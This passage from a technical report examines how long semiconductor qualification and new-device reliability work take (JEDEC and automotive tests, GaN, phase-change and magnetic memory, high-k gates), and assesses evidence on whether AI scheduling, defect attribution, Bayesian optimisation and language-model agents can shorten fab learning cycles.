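| Life test, 1,000 hours | 42 | 42 |
| **Total if all chips pass** | **120** | **264** |
| Total after one failed test | 261 | 549 |
| Total after two failed tests | 402 | 834 |

After each failure, the table adds three weeks for analysis and then repeats everything with new lots. With two failures at the ordinary pace, the total is 27 months, and the chips spend 15 percent of that time in the oven. This treatment of failures is pessimistic, because JEDEC lets a maker qualify a changed chip while it is still working on the permanent fix, if it can show that it has contained the problem. Even a maker that passes the first time needs four to nine months from the first wafer.

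Only part of that time counts toward Q, the testing time that cannot overlap with learning cycles. The fab would be making wafers anyway, and engineers can begin level 1 tests on partly finished ones. If the maker starts the qualification lots while other work continues, Q could shrink to the packaging and the life test, which take about eight weeks in the hurried case.

The maker can overlap the stages that far only if it stops changing the process, but yield engineers change it constantly. JEDEC requires requalification after many kinds of change, including a new gate material, wiring metal or type of lithography. It also treats a shrink of more than 20 percent in the smallest feature as a new process. Small drifts can also affect test results. Shauly notes that hot-carrier lifetime is very sensitive to gate length and may vary widely within a process's normal range, so a lot with slightly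 long gates could pass when the average lot would fail.

A maker can still make some changes to the process during the freeze. JEDEC lists which tests to repeat after each kind of change, and it exempts adjustments within the range that the maker has already specified. TSMC was still raising N2's yield in the year it completed the node's reliability qualification. JEDEC's rules also let a maker reuse evidence, so a new product in a family that has already qualified needs tests on only one lot instead of three.

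Customers add their own tests, which can take much longer than the standard ones. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months*, Samsung finished developing a 12-layer version of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside AI processors, in February 2024 but reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025. It was already supplying the same generation of memory to AMD and Broadcom. RCR Wireless News' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips* attributes Samsung's earlier failures to Nvidia's performance and heat requirements.

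Most of the 19 months probably went on changing the chip. TrendForce cites a Korean report that the head of Samsung's chip division ordered a redesign to deal with the heat, after which the company ran its own tests before Nvidia's official one. Reports of the approval rely on unnamed industry sources, and the problem seems to have been meeting the memory's specification rather than how long the memory would last. Still, the wait for a customer's approval delayed the product by more than ten times the length of a life test.

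Some delays continue after testing is finished. Diodes Incorporated, which makes simple chips, qualified an additional fab in Maine and had finished the reliability tests by the time it told customers on 28 March 2024. According to the company's *Additional Wafer Source SPFAB* (2024), the change would take effect 90 days later, on 26 June.

Car makers have the strictest requirements. JESD47 excludes chips that sit under the bonnet, and suppliers follow AEC-Q100 for these instead. The AEC-Q100 early-life test uses 800 chips from each of three lots, according to a comparison by Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues, though Shauly says that typical samples exceed 5,000. For the hottest grade, a table from ASM International, a society for materials engineers, gives a storage test of 1,000 hours at 175 °C or 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) at 150 °C.

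The same grade can require 2,000 cycles of heating and cooling. TopLine's *Qual Flow Chart for AEC* (2011), a vendor's plan for simple components, allows 102 days for 1,000 cycles. At that rate, 2,000 cycles would take nearly seven months. A chamber that ran two cycles an hour would finish them in six weeks, so the length of the test depends heavily on the equipment.

Reusing data also helps. The chip maker onsemi qualified one automotive part partly with results from a related product, including a life test in which all 231 chips survived 1,000 hours at 150 °C.

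Heat under the bonnet also reduces how much the oven test speeds up ageing. If a chip runs at 125 °C in the car and 150 °C in the oven, an activation energy of 0.7 eV gives an acceleration factor of only 3.3, compared with 78 for a chip that runs at 55 °C and goes through the usual test. A car driven for an hour and a half a day for 15 years accumulates about 8,200 hours. If the chip spent all of them at 125 °C, the oven test would take about 2,450 hours, or more than 14 weeks, and testing any practical number of extra chips would not shorten it for wear-out.

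## Why do new kinds of device take longer?

Testing a chip in an oven can stand in for years of use only if heat speeds up the failure that would eventually occur in use. Engineers know how silicon chips are likely to fail and have measured how each kind of failure responds to heat and voltage. With a new material, nobody knows at first which failure to expect, so a chip that survives 1,000 hours in the oven may still fail early in use.

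### Speeding up the wrong failure

*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) distinguishes qualitative tests, in which engineers stress a device until something breaks to reveal its weak points, from quantitative tests, in which they predict its lifetime. For a quantitative test, they generally need to know the failure modes in advance and have some idea how each responds to stress. Engineers therefore need to spend time breaking a new device before they can design its lifetime test.

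Too much stress in a test can cause a failure that would never occur in use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at two currents and six temperatures. A new failure mode appeared at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes. Engineers at first included those results in their model, which then predicted physically impossible lifetimes for normal use. The impossible lifetimes exposed the problem, but a plausible wrong answer might have gone unnoticed. Their review also cites engineers who made a costly effort to remove a failure that only the test could cause.

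Stress testing can also hide a real failure. Suppose a new device can fail in two ways, each with a different energy barrier. The Arrhenius relation gives the lifetime for each at 55 °C.

| Failure | Energy barrier | Life at 125 °C | Life at 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 eV | 2,000 hours | 115 years |
| B | 0.3 eV | 10,000 hours | 7 years |

In the oven, failure A kills every device before failure B can occur. Engineers who know only about A will promise a century of life, but customers will start losing devices after seven years. Both failures take 2.3 years at about 96 °C, and B comes first only below that temperature. To catch B sooner, engineers have to suspect that it exists, then either measure the slow damage before it becomes fatal or build a test structure in which A can't happen.

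Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer Evans, who considered an acceleration factor of 10 reasonable and thought much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". The usual assumption for silicon, an activation energy of 0.7 eV, gives a factor of 78. An oven test can simulate ten years of use in 47 days at a factor of 78, but needs a year at a factor of 10. Decades of field experience support the larger factor for silicon, though even there it is partly convention, and a device that has never been sold has no such record.

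*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes cases in which a maker stresses a handful of units at one very high level and treats their survival as proof of reliability. Testing at a single stress level can't show how the failure rate changes with stress, so the maker has to assume the acceleration factor.

### Gallium nitride

Gallium nitride transistors are an example of engineers applying silicon's tests to another material. Gallium nitride withstands stronger electric fields than silicon, so it suits power transistors, the switches that convert voltages in chargers and power supplies. *Achieving GaN Products With Lifetime Reliability* (Bahl, 2021) dates the first gallium nitride transistors to 28 years earlier and the development of power versions to the early 2000s. Bahl works for Texas Instruments, which sells gallium nitride transistors.

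The silicon tests date from the mid-1990s, when memory and logic chips dominated the market. The standard life test was meant to reproduce the electric field a chip experiences over its life. It did not cover the moment when a device in a power supply switches.

That moment matters because, in hard switching, a transistor briefly carries a large current while the voltage across it is still high. The strong field creates high-energy electrons, called hot carriers, and some get stuck in the material around the channel, the thin layer that carries the current. Their negative charge repels other electrons, so the channel conducts less well when the transistor is on, which wastes more power and heats the transistor.

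The trapped charge leaks away when the voltage drops, so engineers have to measure the resistance within the switching cycle. A technician who tests the part after taking it out of the oven may find nothing wrong. Bahl reports that devices made with processes that had passed the traditional silicon tests could still overheat and lose efficiency in hard-switched equipment.

Texas Instruments built a circuit that switches the transistor thousands of times a second at 480 volts and keeps it on for only about 0.5 percent of the time, so that little charge can escape. The company runs this test for 1,000 hours, as long as the old one, so the extra years were spent working out what to test.

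Bahl claims a failure rate of 0.8 FIT for one product over ten years at 480 volts and 125 °C, from a model based on 1.8 million device-hours of testing. Without acceleration, that much testing with no failures would show only that the rate is below about 500 FIT, at 60 percent confidence. The claimed rate is about 600 times lower because of the model and the harsher test conditions.

Even among gallium nitride devices, results for one type do not always apply to another. Texas Instruments found that hard switching stressed its own parts more than soft switching did, but Bahl cites reports that soft switching, which is usually gentler, raises resistance more in some other types of device.

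Shared guidelines took longer still. JEDEC formed a committee for these materials in October 2017. Its guideline for switching reliability, JEP180, came out more than two years later, in early 2020, and JEDEC acknowledged then that the silicon tests might not apply to gallium nitride. A method for continuous switching followed in January 2021 (Kalnoskas, 2021). A guideline for breakdown while the transistor is off came out around the start of 2024, according to *JEDEC committee releases key guidelines for GaN power device reliability assessment* (Kalnoskas, 2024).

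Manufacturers were selling the transistors before any of these guidelines existed, so their absence did not prevent a first product. It probably mattered more to cautious buyers. The chair of the JEDEC committee expected JEP180 to help most in cars and industrial equipment.

A material that is already on sale may need new reliability tests before it can be used in a new environment. *High-temperature operation of III-nitride high-electron-mobility transistors* (2026), a review of transistors made from gallium nitride and related compounds, finds a persistent gap between short demonstrations in extreme heat and proof of long life. It identifies the lack of long-term data in hot, chemically reactive surroundings as the main obstacle. Tests in a vacuum or an inert gas don't show the damage that oxygen and corrosive gases cause.

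### A memory that fails in two directions

Phase-change memory stores a bit in a speck of alloy that can be either crystalline, with low electrical resistance, or glassy, with high resistance. A short, intense pulse of heat melts the speck, which then cools too quickly to crystallise. A longer, gentler pulse makes it crystallise again. Engineers have to establish a cell's endurance (how many times it can be rewritten), retention (how long it keeps its data) and drift (how much its resistance changes after it is written).

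Endurance is often the quickest to test, because engineers can write to the memory cells faster. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing that lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week and about 10 months at 112. The method assumes that the faster pace does not change how many cycles the part survives. A memory cell written every microsecond reaches 100 million cycles in under two minutes, but it may run hotter than a cell that rests between writes.

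Retention fails when the glass slowly crystallises and its resistance falls. Crystallisation has a high energy barrier, around 2.5 eV in common alloys. The Arrhenius relation gives an acceleration factor of about 250,000 between 85 °C and 150 °C, so roughly 20 minutes in an oven at 150 °C is equivalent to ten years of storage at 85 °C.

Drift works in the opposite direction. The atoms in the glass settle into a more stable arrangement, and the resistance R rises with time t roughly as

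R(t) = R(t₀) × (t / t₀)^ν

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement and the exponent ν is often about 0.1. Resistance measured one second after writing will have tripled after a day and risen sevenfold after ten years.

Resistance drift does not harm a phase-change memory cell that holds one bit, because it only widens the gap between the high and low levels. But a two-bit cell needs four resistance levels, and the middle ones can drift into the range of the level above. A hot bake greatly speeds up crystallisation, so engineers learn little about drift from it. A maker that relied on the bake alone could approve a two-bit memory that produces read errors within days at room temperature.

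Engineers can measure drift quickly once they know about it. The formula gives the same 26 percent rise for every tenfold increase in time, and the first day covers nearly five of the eight and a half tenfold increases between one second and ten years.

### High-k metal gates

The best-documented change of transistor material is the one Intel made in 2007. For decades the insulating film under the gate was silicon dioxide. By 2003 it was five atoms thick, and electrons leaked through it. Intel replaced it with a "high-k" material, which transmits the gate's electric field better. A film with six times the k can be six times as thick and still let the gate control the transistor equally well.

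Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) dates the start of Intel's research to about 1996. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account from inside the company, describes how the team began with simple capacitors, which are much faster to make than transistors. For two years every material performed badly because charge became trapped in it, and each cycle of charging changed how the capacitor behaved. The cause was the team's method of depositing the films, which left tiny pockets in the surface. Atomic layer deposition produced smoother films and largely eliminated the trapping.

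The team then built transistors, but these needed too much voltage to turn on, and current moved through them slowly. Simulations suggested that vibrations in the new insulator were scattering the electrons, and that a metal gate would screen out the vibrations better than the usual silicon gate. Experiments confirmed this, but the team then had to find two metals, one for each type of transistor on a chip. Nobody could have seen the gate problem while the films still trapped charge, so these faults appeared one after another.

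Intel had good transistors by mid-2003, made on an older process. In late 2004 it committed to using them in its next generation. The first full memory test chip, with more than a billion transistors, worked in January 2006, and processors went on sale in November 2007.

Much of the doubt about high-k had concerned reliability. John Suehle of NIST told Physics Today that people had never thought high-k could be a commercial product, because trapped charge made the transistors' behavior shift over time. *BTI reliability of 45 nm high-K + metal-gate process technology* (Pae, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2008) reports that Intel's early films had this problem. The final process aged about as fast as the old one, even at a 30 percent stronger electric field.

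Pae and colleagues found that one type of transistor aged mainly because electrons became trapped in the new film and the layer beneath it, while the other type aged much as before. A year later, *Reliability for manufacturing on 45nm logic technology* (Kasim, Connor and colleagues, 2009) described very fast tests that let Intel sample large numbers of transistors during volume production. Intel could presumably trust such harsh tests because it now understood the failures.

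### Fins, nanosheets and magnetic memory

Hitachi researchers demonstrated a fin-shaped transistor in 1989, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Intel disclosed its own version 13 years later. In 1989 the industry was making chips with features of about 800 nanometres, and flat transistors worked well. They began to leak badly only below about 25 nanometres. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began working on the leakage problem in 1997, when production transistors were ten times that size, and presented its fin transistor in 1999.

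The main technical obstacle was making the fins uniform. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the fins in Intel's first product were 8 nanometres wide and 34 nanometres high. A fin just one nanometre too wide is off by an eighth, and the gate controls it less well than it controls the neighbouring fins.

The gate-all-around transistor may be slightly older than the fin transistor. Wikipedia's *List of semiconductor scale examples* credits one to Toshiba, apparently in December 1988. The stacked-nanosheet version came later, and IBM and its partners presented it in 2017 as a candidate for 5 nm chips. Samsung began volume production of a gate-all-around process in 2022, and TSMC followed with N2 in 2025. To make the sheets, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the narrow gaps with insulator and metal.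 The main obstacle was yield, because an etch that goes slightly too far damages the sheets and a badly filled gap ruins the transistor.

Magnetic memory stores a bit as the direction in which a thin metal layer is magnetised. In 1995, laboratories showed an effect strong enough to read such a bit at room temperature. Freescale sold the first stand-alone magnetic memory chip in 2006, and Samsung began shipping magnetic memory embedded in a logic chip in 2019.

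The main difficulty was that a cell should be hard to flip by accident and easy to flip on purpose. Heat flips a cell after an average time of about

τ = 1 nanosecond × e^Δ

where Δ is the energy barrier between the two directions divided by kT. An average of ten years needs a Δ of 40, but by then most cells in an array would have flipped at least once. To lose fewer than one bit in a megabit over ten years, Δ has to be at least 54. A higher barrier also takes more current to write, and in the usual design that current passes through an insulating film about a nanometre thick, which wears out faster as a result.

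Embedded memory also has to keep its data through soldering, because many customers load software before they solder the chip to a board at about 260 °C. A cell with a Δ of 60 at room temperature has a Δ of only 34 at that temperature, even if the barrier does not change. In 90 seconds, a megabit array would lose about 200 bits. Magnetic memory also had yield problems. Its magnetic layers have to withstand about 400 °C while the fab builds the wiring above them, and etching them can leave metal on the sides that short-circuits the cell.

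### What the gaps measure

| Device | First demonstration | First volume product | Gap | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | 2003, after seven years of search | 2007 | 4 years | Trapped charge (performance and reliability) |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2011 | 22 years | Uniform fins (yield), and little need |
| Gate-all-around | About 1988 | 2022 | About 34 years | Forming and filling the gaps (yield), and little need |
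| Embedded magnetic memory | 1995 | 2019 | 24 years | Retention against write current (reliability), and etching (yield) |

The fourth column includes time before the new device was needed, so it can overstate how long development takes. Chipmakers did not need FinFETs until flat transistors could no longer be shrunk effectively, and did not need nanosheets until fins reached the same limit. Similarly, there was little need for embedded magnetic memory until flash became too difficult to build into chips at nodes smaller than about 28 nm.

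Part of each delay in adopting a new device was a business choice, since rival companies faced the same physics but switched at different times. Real World Tech's *Process Technology at IEDM 2008* reports that Intel switched to a new gate insulator at 45 nm, while most makers kept the old one and stopped thinning it. IBM's alliance planned to switch at 32 nm. Similarly, the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* reports that Intel adopted fins at 22 nm, while TSMC and the Taiwanese foundry UMC used flat transistors. TSMC and Samsung moved to fins at 16 nm.

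High-k is the best evidence that urgency shortens the gap. By April 2005, SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, had worked on high-k for eight years. *Engineers Achieve Breakthroughs Enabling Implementation of High-k Dielectrics* (2005) says that the industry's roadmap placed first volume production at 45 nm in 2010, and that the new transistors still needed good speed, reliability and control of the switching voltage. Intel was selling them by November 2007, 31 months after April 2005. The roadmap may have defined 45 nm slightly differently from Intel, so the lead over the schedule could be less than three years.

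Leakage gave Intel a strong reason to hurry. Bohr and colleagues write that it rose about 100-fold in two years, overheating laptops and draining their batteries. Universities evaluated hundreds of material combinations in parallel, but Intel still needed about seven years to get from the start of its search to good transistors, partly because engineers could not see some faults until they had fixed others.

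The last part of the path varies less in length than the whole. Intel's high-k process took 22 months from its first working memory chip to a product on sale, and Tri-Gate took about two years from a similar chip to production. TSMC's N2 took at least 30 months from a memory array that yielded over 50 percent. If each pass takes 50 days and analysis takes three weeks, 22 months is enough for about nine learning cycles in a row. The memory chips were not all at the same stage, though, and Intel's intervals may reflect its two-year schedule as much as the work required.

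These four histories cover only devices that eventually succeeded. A fair estimate for a device chosen today would also have to include devices that companies abandoned.

### Devices proposed for AI computing

Gallium nitride power devices are the new devices closest to AI data centres, in the power supplies rather than the processors. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026), a review, still warns that designers must supplement the standard hot life test with dynamic tests that resemble the real system, and that each acceleration factor should correspond to a real failure mechanism. The review came more than 30 years after the first gallium nitride transistor and six years after JEP180. Data centres run continuously, so a part that ages badly interrupts service as well as costing money to replace.

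Analog memory arrays store each number in a neural network as the conductance of a memory cell. The array multiplies and adds as currents flow through the cells and combine in a shared wire. Conductance drift is far more serious in these arrays than in ordinary storage. If two phase-change cells have the same conductance one second after writing, but one has a drift exponent of 0.08 and the other 0.12, the first conducts 58 percent more than the second after a day. A single correction factor can offset the average drift but not the differences between cells.

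A cell could qualify as a memory and still be useless for analog computing. TSMC's 12 nm resistive memory qualified for consumer products in 2025, but as storage, which is a much easier test than holding a precise value for years.

The obvious problem with carbon nanotubes is purity. About a third of normally grown nanotubes are metallic and can't be switched off, so manufacturers have to separate them from the semiconducting ones. A processor with 10 billion transistors and five tubes in each would contain 50 billion tubes. Even if 99.9999 percent were semiconducting, 50,000 would be metallic. TSMC's record-setting nanotube transistor of 2025 doesn't show how many of 10 billion would work or how they would age.

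Researchers have built small circuits from two-dimensional semiconductors, which are sheets a few atoms thick. In 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a working processor with 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulfide. In a test array, 99.77 percent of the inverters worked. Each inverter has two transistors, so about one transistor in 900 failed. At that rate a chip with a billion transistors would have more than a million dead ones. The failure rate has to fall about a million-fold before ordinary yield learning is enough for a chip that size.

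Co-packaged optics places the parts that convert electrical signals to light beside the processor or network chip, instead of in a plug at the edge of the box. It has more field data than the others. In October 2025 Broadcom, which makes such parts, said that Meta had run them for a million port-hours without a link interruption. The formula used for life tests puts the failure rate below 916 FIT at 60 percent confidence. At 916 FIT, a cluster with 100,000 ports would lose a port every 11 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but a million port-hours are too few to show it. Lasers also wear out, and a short trial on many ports would not reveal that.

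## Can AI reduce the number or length of learning cycles?

Intel took about seven years to find a gate insulator and metals that worked together, partly because some faults stayed hidden until engineers had fixed others. AI could shorten a search like that by cutting the time that wafers wait in the fab, finding the cause of a fault sooner after each cycle, or choosing experiments so well that engineers need fewer cycles. Most of the measurements from working fabs concern waiting time, but reducing it probably helps a development team least, because its test wafers already skip most of the queues.

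### Less waiting in the fab

Whenever a machine becomes free, the fab must choose which waiting lot to process next, a decision engineers call dispatching. Most fabs use fixed rules, such as taking the lot that arrived first, has the shortest job or is closest to missing its due date. A learned dispatcher replaces the rule with a neural network. Its developers train the network by reinforcement learning, which means they run it in a simulated fab, score the results (for example, by how many wafers the fab processes) and adjust the network to raise the score.

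In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, one of whom works for the European chip maker STMicroelectronics, used a simulator built on real industrial data. They trained several networks on the records of a dispatcher that picked lots at random, then tested them on ten operating scenarios held back from training. The best network raised throughput by 18.0 percent compared with taking the first lot to arrive. Always taking the shortest job raised it by 13.9 percent, and each figure has a margin of error of four or five points, so the network may be no better than the shortest-job rule.

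Gains shrink further when the existing rules are good. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, tested dispatchers on two public fab models and a simulation of a real fab. Several of them work for the German chip maker Infineon. On the public models, lateness fell by more than 10 percent and throughput rose by a few percent. In the simulation of the real fab, lateness fell by at most 4 percent and throughput rose by at most 1 percent. That fab made more than ten times as many products as the larger public model, and machines of the same type could not all run the same jobs. Specialists had also tuned its dispatching rules for each group of machines, which made them the hardest to beat.

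In the larger public model, always processing the shortest job first finished 21 percent fewer wafers than processing lots in order of arrival. Yeganeh and colleagues found the opposite in their simulator. The two studies may count output differently, but a large gain over a simple rule in one simulator is weak evidence of a gain in a real fab.

Some fabs already use such software in production. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the memory maker Micron that adjusts the weights in the existing dispatching rule for each machine. Its developers rewarded it for getting more wafers through the bottleneck machines without breaking the limits on how long wafers may wait between certain steps. The paper charts the improvement for each shift, but the chart can't show a loss. It shows zero for any shift in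 which the system did no better than the engineers' settings, because the fab then went back to those settings. Some of the team work for minds.ai, which developed the system with Micron.

Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell (2022), in *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography*, compared several months of production before and after Seagate installed a scheduler for the lithography machines at its factory in Northern Ireland, which makes recording heads for hard disks. The scheduler produces a new plan every five minutes using mathematical optimisation, not learning from data. On one of four groups of machines, throughput rose by 9.4 percent and the time lots spent queueing fell by 4.3 percent. The comparison cannot separate the scheduler's effect from anything else that changed in those months, and two of the three authors work for Flexciton, which sells the scheduler.

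A later version of the software plans for the whole fab. In an example from *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022), the scheduler held one wafer back for four hours because the machine for its next step was under maintenance. Other wafers went first, and the delayed one lost almost no time because it would have had to wait anyway. The paper also cites an earlier result in which high-priority wafers had a 43 percent shorter cycle time. The software then scheduled only one group of machines at a time, so the figure may not cover the whole route through the fab. In its sales material, Flexciton (2025) claims 8 to 10 percent shorter cycle times from better planning and 6 to 8 percent more output from better scheduling.

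If the claim about cycle time is right, an ordinary lot would finish in about 108 to 110 days instead of 120. A priority lot that takes 50 days would save far fewer days because it spends little time waiting.

A fab can use extra capacity to start more wafers or to shorten its queues. By Kingman's formula, lots wait about 10 percent less for a machine at 90 percent utilisation if it becomes 1 percent faster and the fab starts no extra wafers. Even the small gain in Infineon's simulated fab could therefore shorten queues noticeably. Seagate seems to have used most of its gain to increase output, as most owners of such expensive machines probably would.

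### Tracing a defect to its cause

After each cycle, engineers have to work out which of a thousand or more steps caused a fault. Fabs record the machine, recipe and time for each wafer at every step. IBM researchers have published two methods that use these records and defect counts to find the likely step.

Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, describe the earlier of the two:

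1. For every step on a wafer's route, the software joins the names of the machine, the recipe, the machine type, the mask layer and other labels into one string of text.
2. It compares the strings by the fragments they share, and represents each step as a list of numbers, x, so that similar steps have similar lists. Evidence about one version of a recipe then also counts towards a slightly different version.
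3. It adds up these lists along the route, after multiplying each by log₁₀(1 + time since the previous step), so that a step after a long wait counts for more. The running total after step k is called z_k.
4. It fits a formula f that predicts the wafer's defect density from the running total, even if the route stops partway.
5. It gives step k a score of f(z_k) − f(z_{k−1}), which is how much the prediction changes when the route includes that step.

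The scores add up to the difference between the starting estimate and the full prediction, so engineers can plot the running sum and look for jumps.

The data came from 787 wafers at the NY CREATES research fab in Albany, New York, each of which had been through hundreds of steps. The researchers looked at one type of defect in the transistor layers. The correlation between predicted and measured defects was 0.61, compared with 0.52 when the software treated every distinct step as unrelated to the others and 0.27 when it ignored what the steps were. For one wafer with many defects, the plot jumped at two points where the wafer had waited unusually long at certain machines.

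One weakness of this method is that its formula treats a route stopped at step k as if every later step were set to zero, and no real wafer has such a history. Another is that it scores steps relative to the average wafer, so a wafer with an average number of defects gives almost no signal. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) instead estimates, at each point on the route, the lowest defect density the wafer could still end up with if every remaining step went as well as possible. A step's score is how much it raises that estimate. The score can't be negative, because even a perfect step only leaves the estimate unchanged.

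Suppose two wafers have identical histories up to step 100, and one ends with 0.1 defects per square centimetre and the other with 0.3. At step 100, both could still have ended with 0.1 or lower, so at least 0.2 defects per square centimetre on the second wafer must come from something that happened to it later.

The best outcome reachable from one state is the best outcome reachable from any of the states the next step could lead to. This is a Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning a sequence of decisions. Nobody can try every route, so a small neural network learns to estimate these best outcomes from the 787 histories. Training makes each estimate as high as possible without exceeding the estimate after the next step, and ties the final estimate to the measured defect density.

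The new method reached a correlation of 0.87, so it accounted for about 76 percent of the variation between wafers, compared with 37 percent at a correlation of 0.61. The idea of the best continuation may not explain the improvement, though, because Idé and Miyaguchi used a neural network for the new method and a simpler linear model for the old one. Miyaguchi and colleagues also reached 0.87 with the old method after adding more information about each step and improving the prediction formula. The new method's clearer advantage is that its scores are easier to read. They again pointed to two long waits, and the team suspected the later one was the main cause of the defect.

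That finding suggests a scheduler might improve yield by preventing long waits at sensitive points, which could prevent some defects. But the scores only show that long waits and defects occurred together. A wafer may wait because a machine broke down, and the breakdown may have done the damage. To find out, engineers would need to split a lot and make only part of it wait. Neither paper reports such a test or says how much time the method saved. The correlations may also be too high if wafers from the same lot ended up in both the training and the test data, because those wafers share most of their history.

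Better diagnosis could still save some time. If it cut the analysis in the earlier 110-day example from three weeks to one, the cycle would take 96 days, 13 percent less, and the wafers would still spend 85 of those days in the fab.

### Seeing more without cutting the chip open

Virtual metrology models estimate results such as film thickness from a machine's sensor readings, so fewer wafers have to stop for measurement. Engineers have also tried using these models to trace the causes of defects, but Idé and Miyaguchi say the common linear versions give only weak clues.

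Guo, Pahlavani and colleagues (2026), in *Feature identification for parameter extraction and defect detection using machine learning*, trained a network to find missing contact holes in images from a microscope that scans a surface with a fine tip. They work for Nearfield Instruments, which sells the microscope. Labelling real images by hand is slow, so they generated artificial ones with known defects, scratches and noise, and their method then refines the network on real images. They report that the network found every contact hole with no false alarms, but they do not give the number of test images or the engineering time saved.

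An electrical test that revealed the cause of a fault could save more time, because engineers would not have to send the chip to a laboratory and destroy it. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (Wong, 2026) describes a network, trained only on simulated circuits, that estimated the contact resistance of both transistors in an inverter from a single voltage curve. The test used separate transistors on a circuit board with added resistors, because the pandemic limited access to better equipment. The work does not show that the method can find a badly filled contact on a production wafer.

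### Lam Research's etching game

The best-known evidence that software can choose better experiments comes from Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) gave engineers and algorithms the same task of finding a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma. The recipe had 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and the result had to meet targets on six measures, including the hole's depth and width and the speed of the etch. An experiment on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so engineers normally test about a hundred recipes out of what may be trillions.

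The contest took place in a simulator. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000 for machine time. The player who met every target for the least money won. The researchers first tried 35,000 random recipes and estimated that each had a 0.003 percent chance of success, or about one success in the whole set.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. On average, the engineers tested four recipes per batch, and 95 percent of the time they changed only one or two settings. The winner spent $105,000, which is a demanding benchmark but a poor estimate of what an average expert would spend, because it comes from one run by the best of six people.

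The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next recipe based on both its predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. They started with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Each of the three algorithms ran 100 times, and the researchers stopped any run that reached $105,000 without meeting the target. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it met the target at $739,000.

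They then had the algorithms take over from the winning engineer partway through, using the engineer's results and a narrower range that the engineer had chosen for each setting. The narrower ranges alone made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed, raising its chance to 0.27 percent. The table shows how often each algorithm finished for less than $105,000.

| Start of the run | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
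|---|---|---|---|
| Random recipes, no expert | under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Earliest of five handover points | 20% | 43% | 42% |

Later handovers lowered the cost up to the third of the five points, where Algorithm 3 met the target at a median cost of $52,000, about half what the expert had spent alone. After that, costs rose again because the engineer was paying for experiments that no longer helped the algorithm much. The engineer was good at finding the right region, and the algorithm was better than the engineer at meeting all six targets at once within it.

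Halving the cost does not halve the number of rounds, because the engineers typically tested four recipes per round for $5,000, while the algorithms tested one for $2,000. The expert's $105,000 therefore paid for about 21 rounds. If the expert had handed over to the algorithm after spending $30,000 (an assumed figure), the pair would have needed six rounds plus 11, or 17 in total. That would have saved only about a fifth of the time if every round took equally long. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once might have saved more.

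### What the simulator leaves out

Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator instead of real wafers, partly because of the cost and partly because variation in incoming wafers, measuring machines and etching chambers would have made the comparison less clear. Engineers in a fab have to work with that variation. The simulator's results varied by only about 2 nanometres between runs.

The game also covered a single step, so it could not show whether a recipe that made a good hole damaged the layer below or left residue that spoiled the next film. Lam had adjusted the simulator to match existing data on a well-known kind of etch, and no such data would exist for a material that nobody had etched before.

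The researchers could identify the best handover point only after trying all five. They say that how to find it in advance is an open question. They expect the best point to come later when there are more settings to explore, which seems likely for a new device.

Engineers develop the recipe for a single process step in short loops, each of which takes far less time than a full pass through the fab. Eliminating a few of these loops shortens development by the full time saved only if the rest of the team is waiting for the recipe. It reduces the number of full passes only if the better recipe also prevents a fault that would otherwise have appeared in a finished wafer.

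### Language models at the controls

Lam's algorithms had no built-in knowledge of etching, and Kanarik and colleagues suggested that adding it would let software take over sooner. Language models already have some of this knowledge from their training text.

*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simple simulation of atomic layer deposition. In this process, each pulse of gas reacts with the surface until no free sites remain, so a longer pulse adds nothing. The agents had to find the best pulse lengths without knowing anything about the particular process, including whether the reaction would stop on its own. They consistently succeeded, and their written reasoning was sound, although their own earlier choices sometimes misled them.

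AI agents can also give inconsistent results. In *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), agents tuned the same kind of process and nearly always reported success. The film grew at close to its maximum rate per cycle, but the pulse lengths varied widely between runs, even when the agents started from the same settings. An unnecessarily long pulse can still give a good film, but it adds time to every wafer the fab makes.

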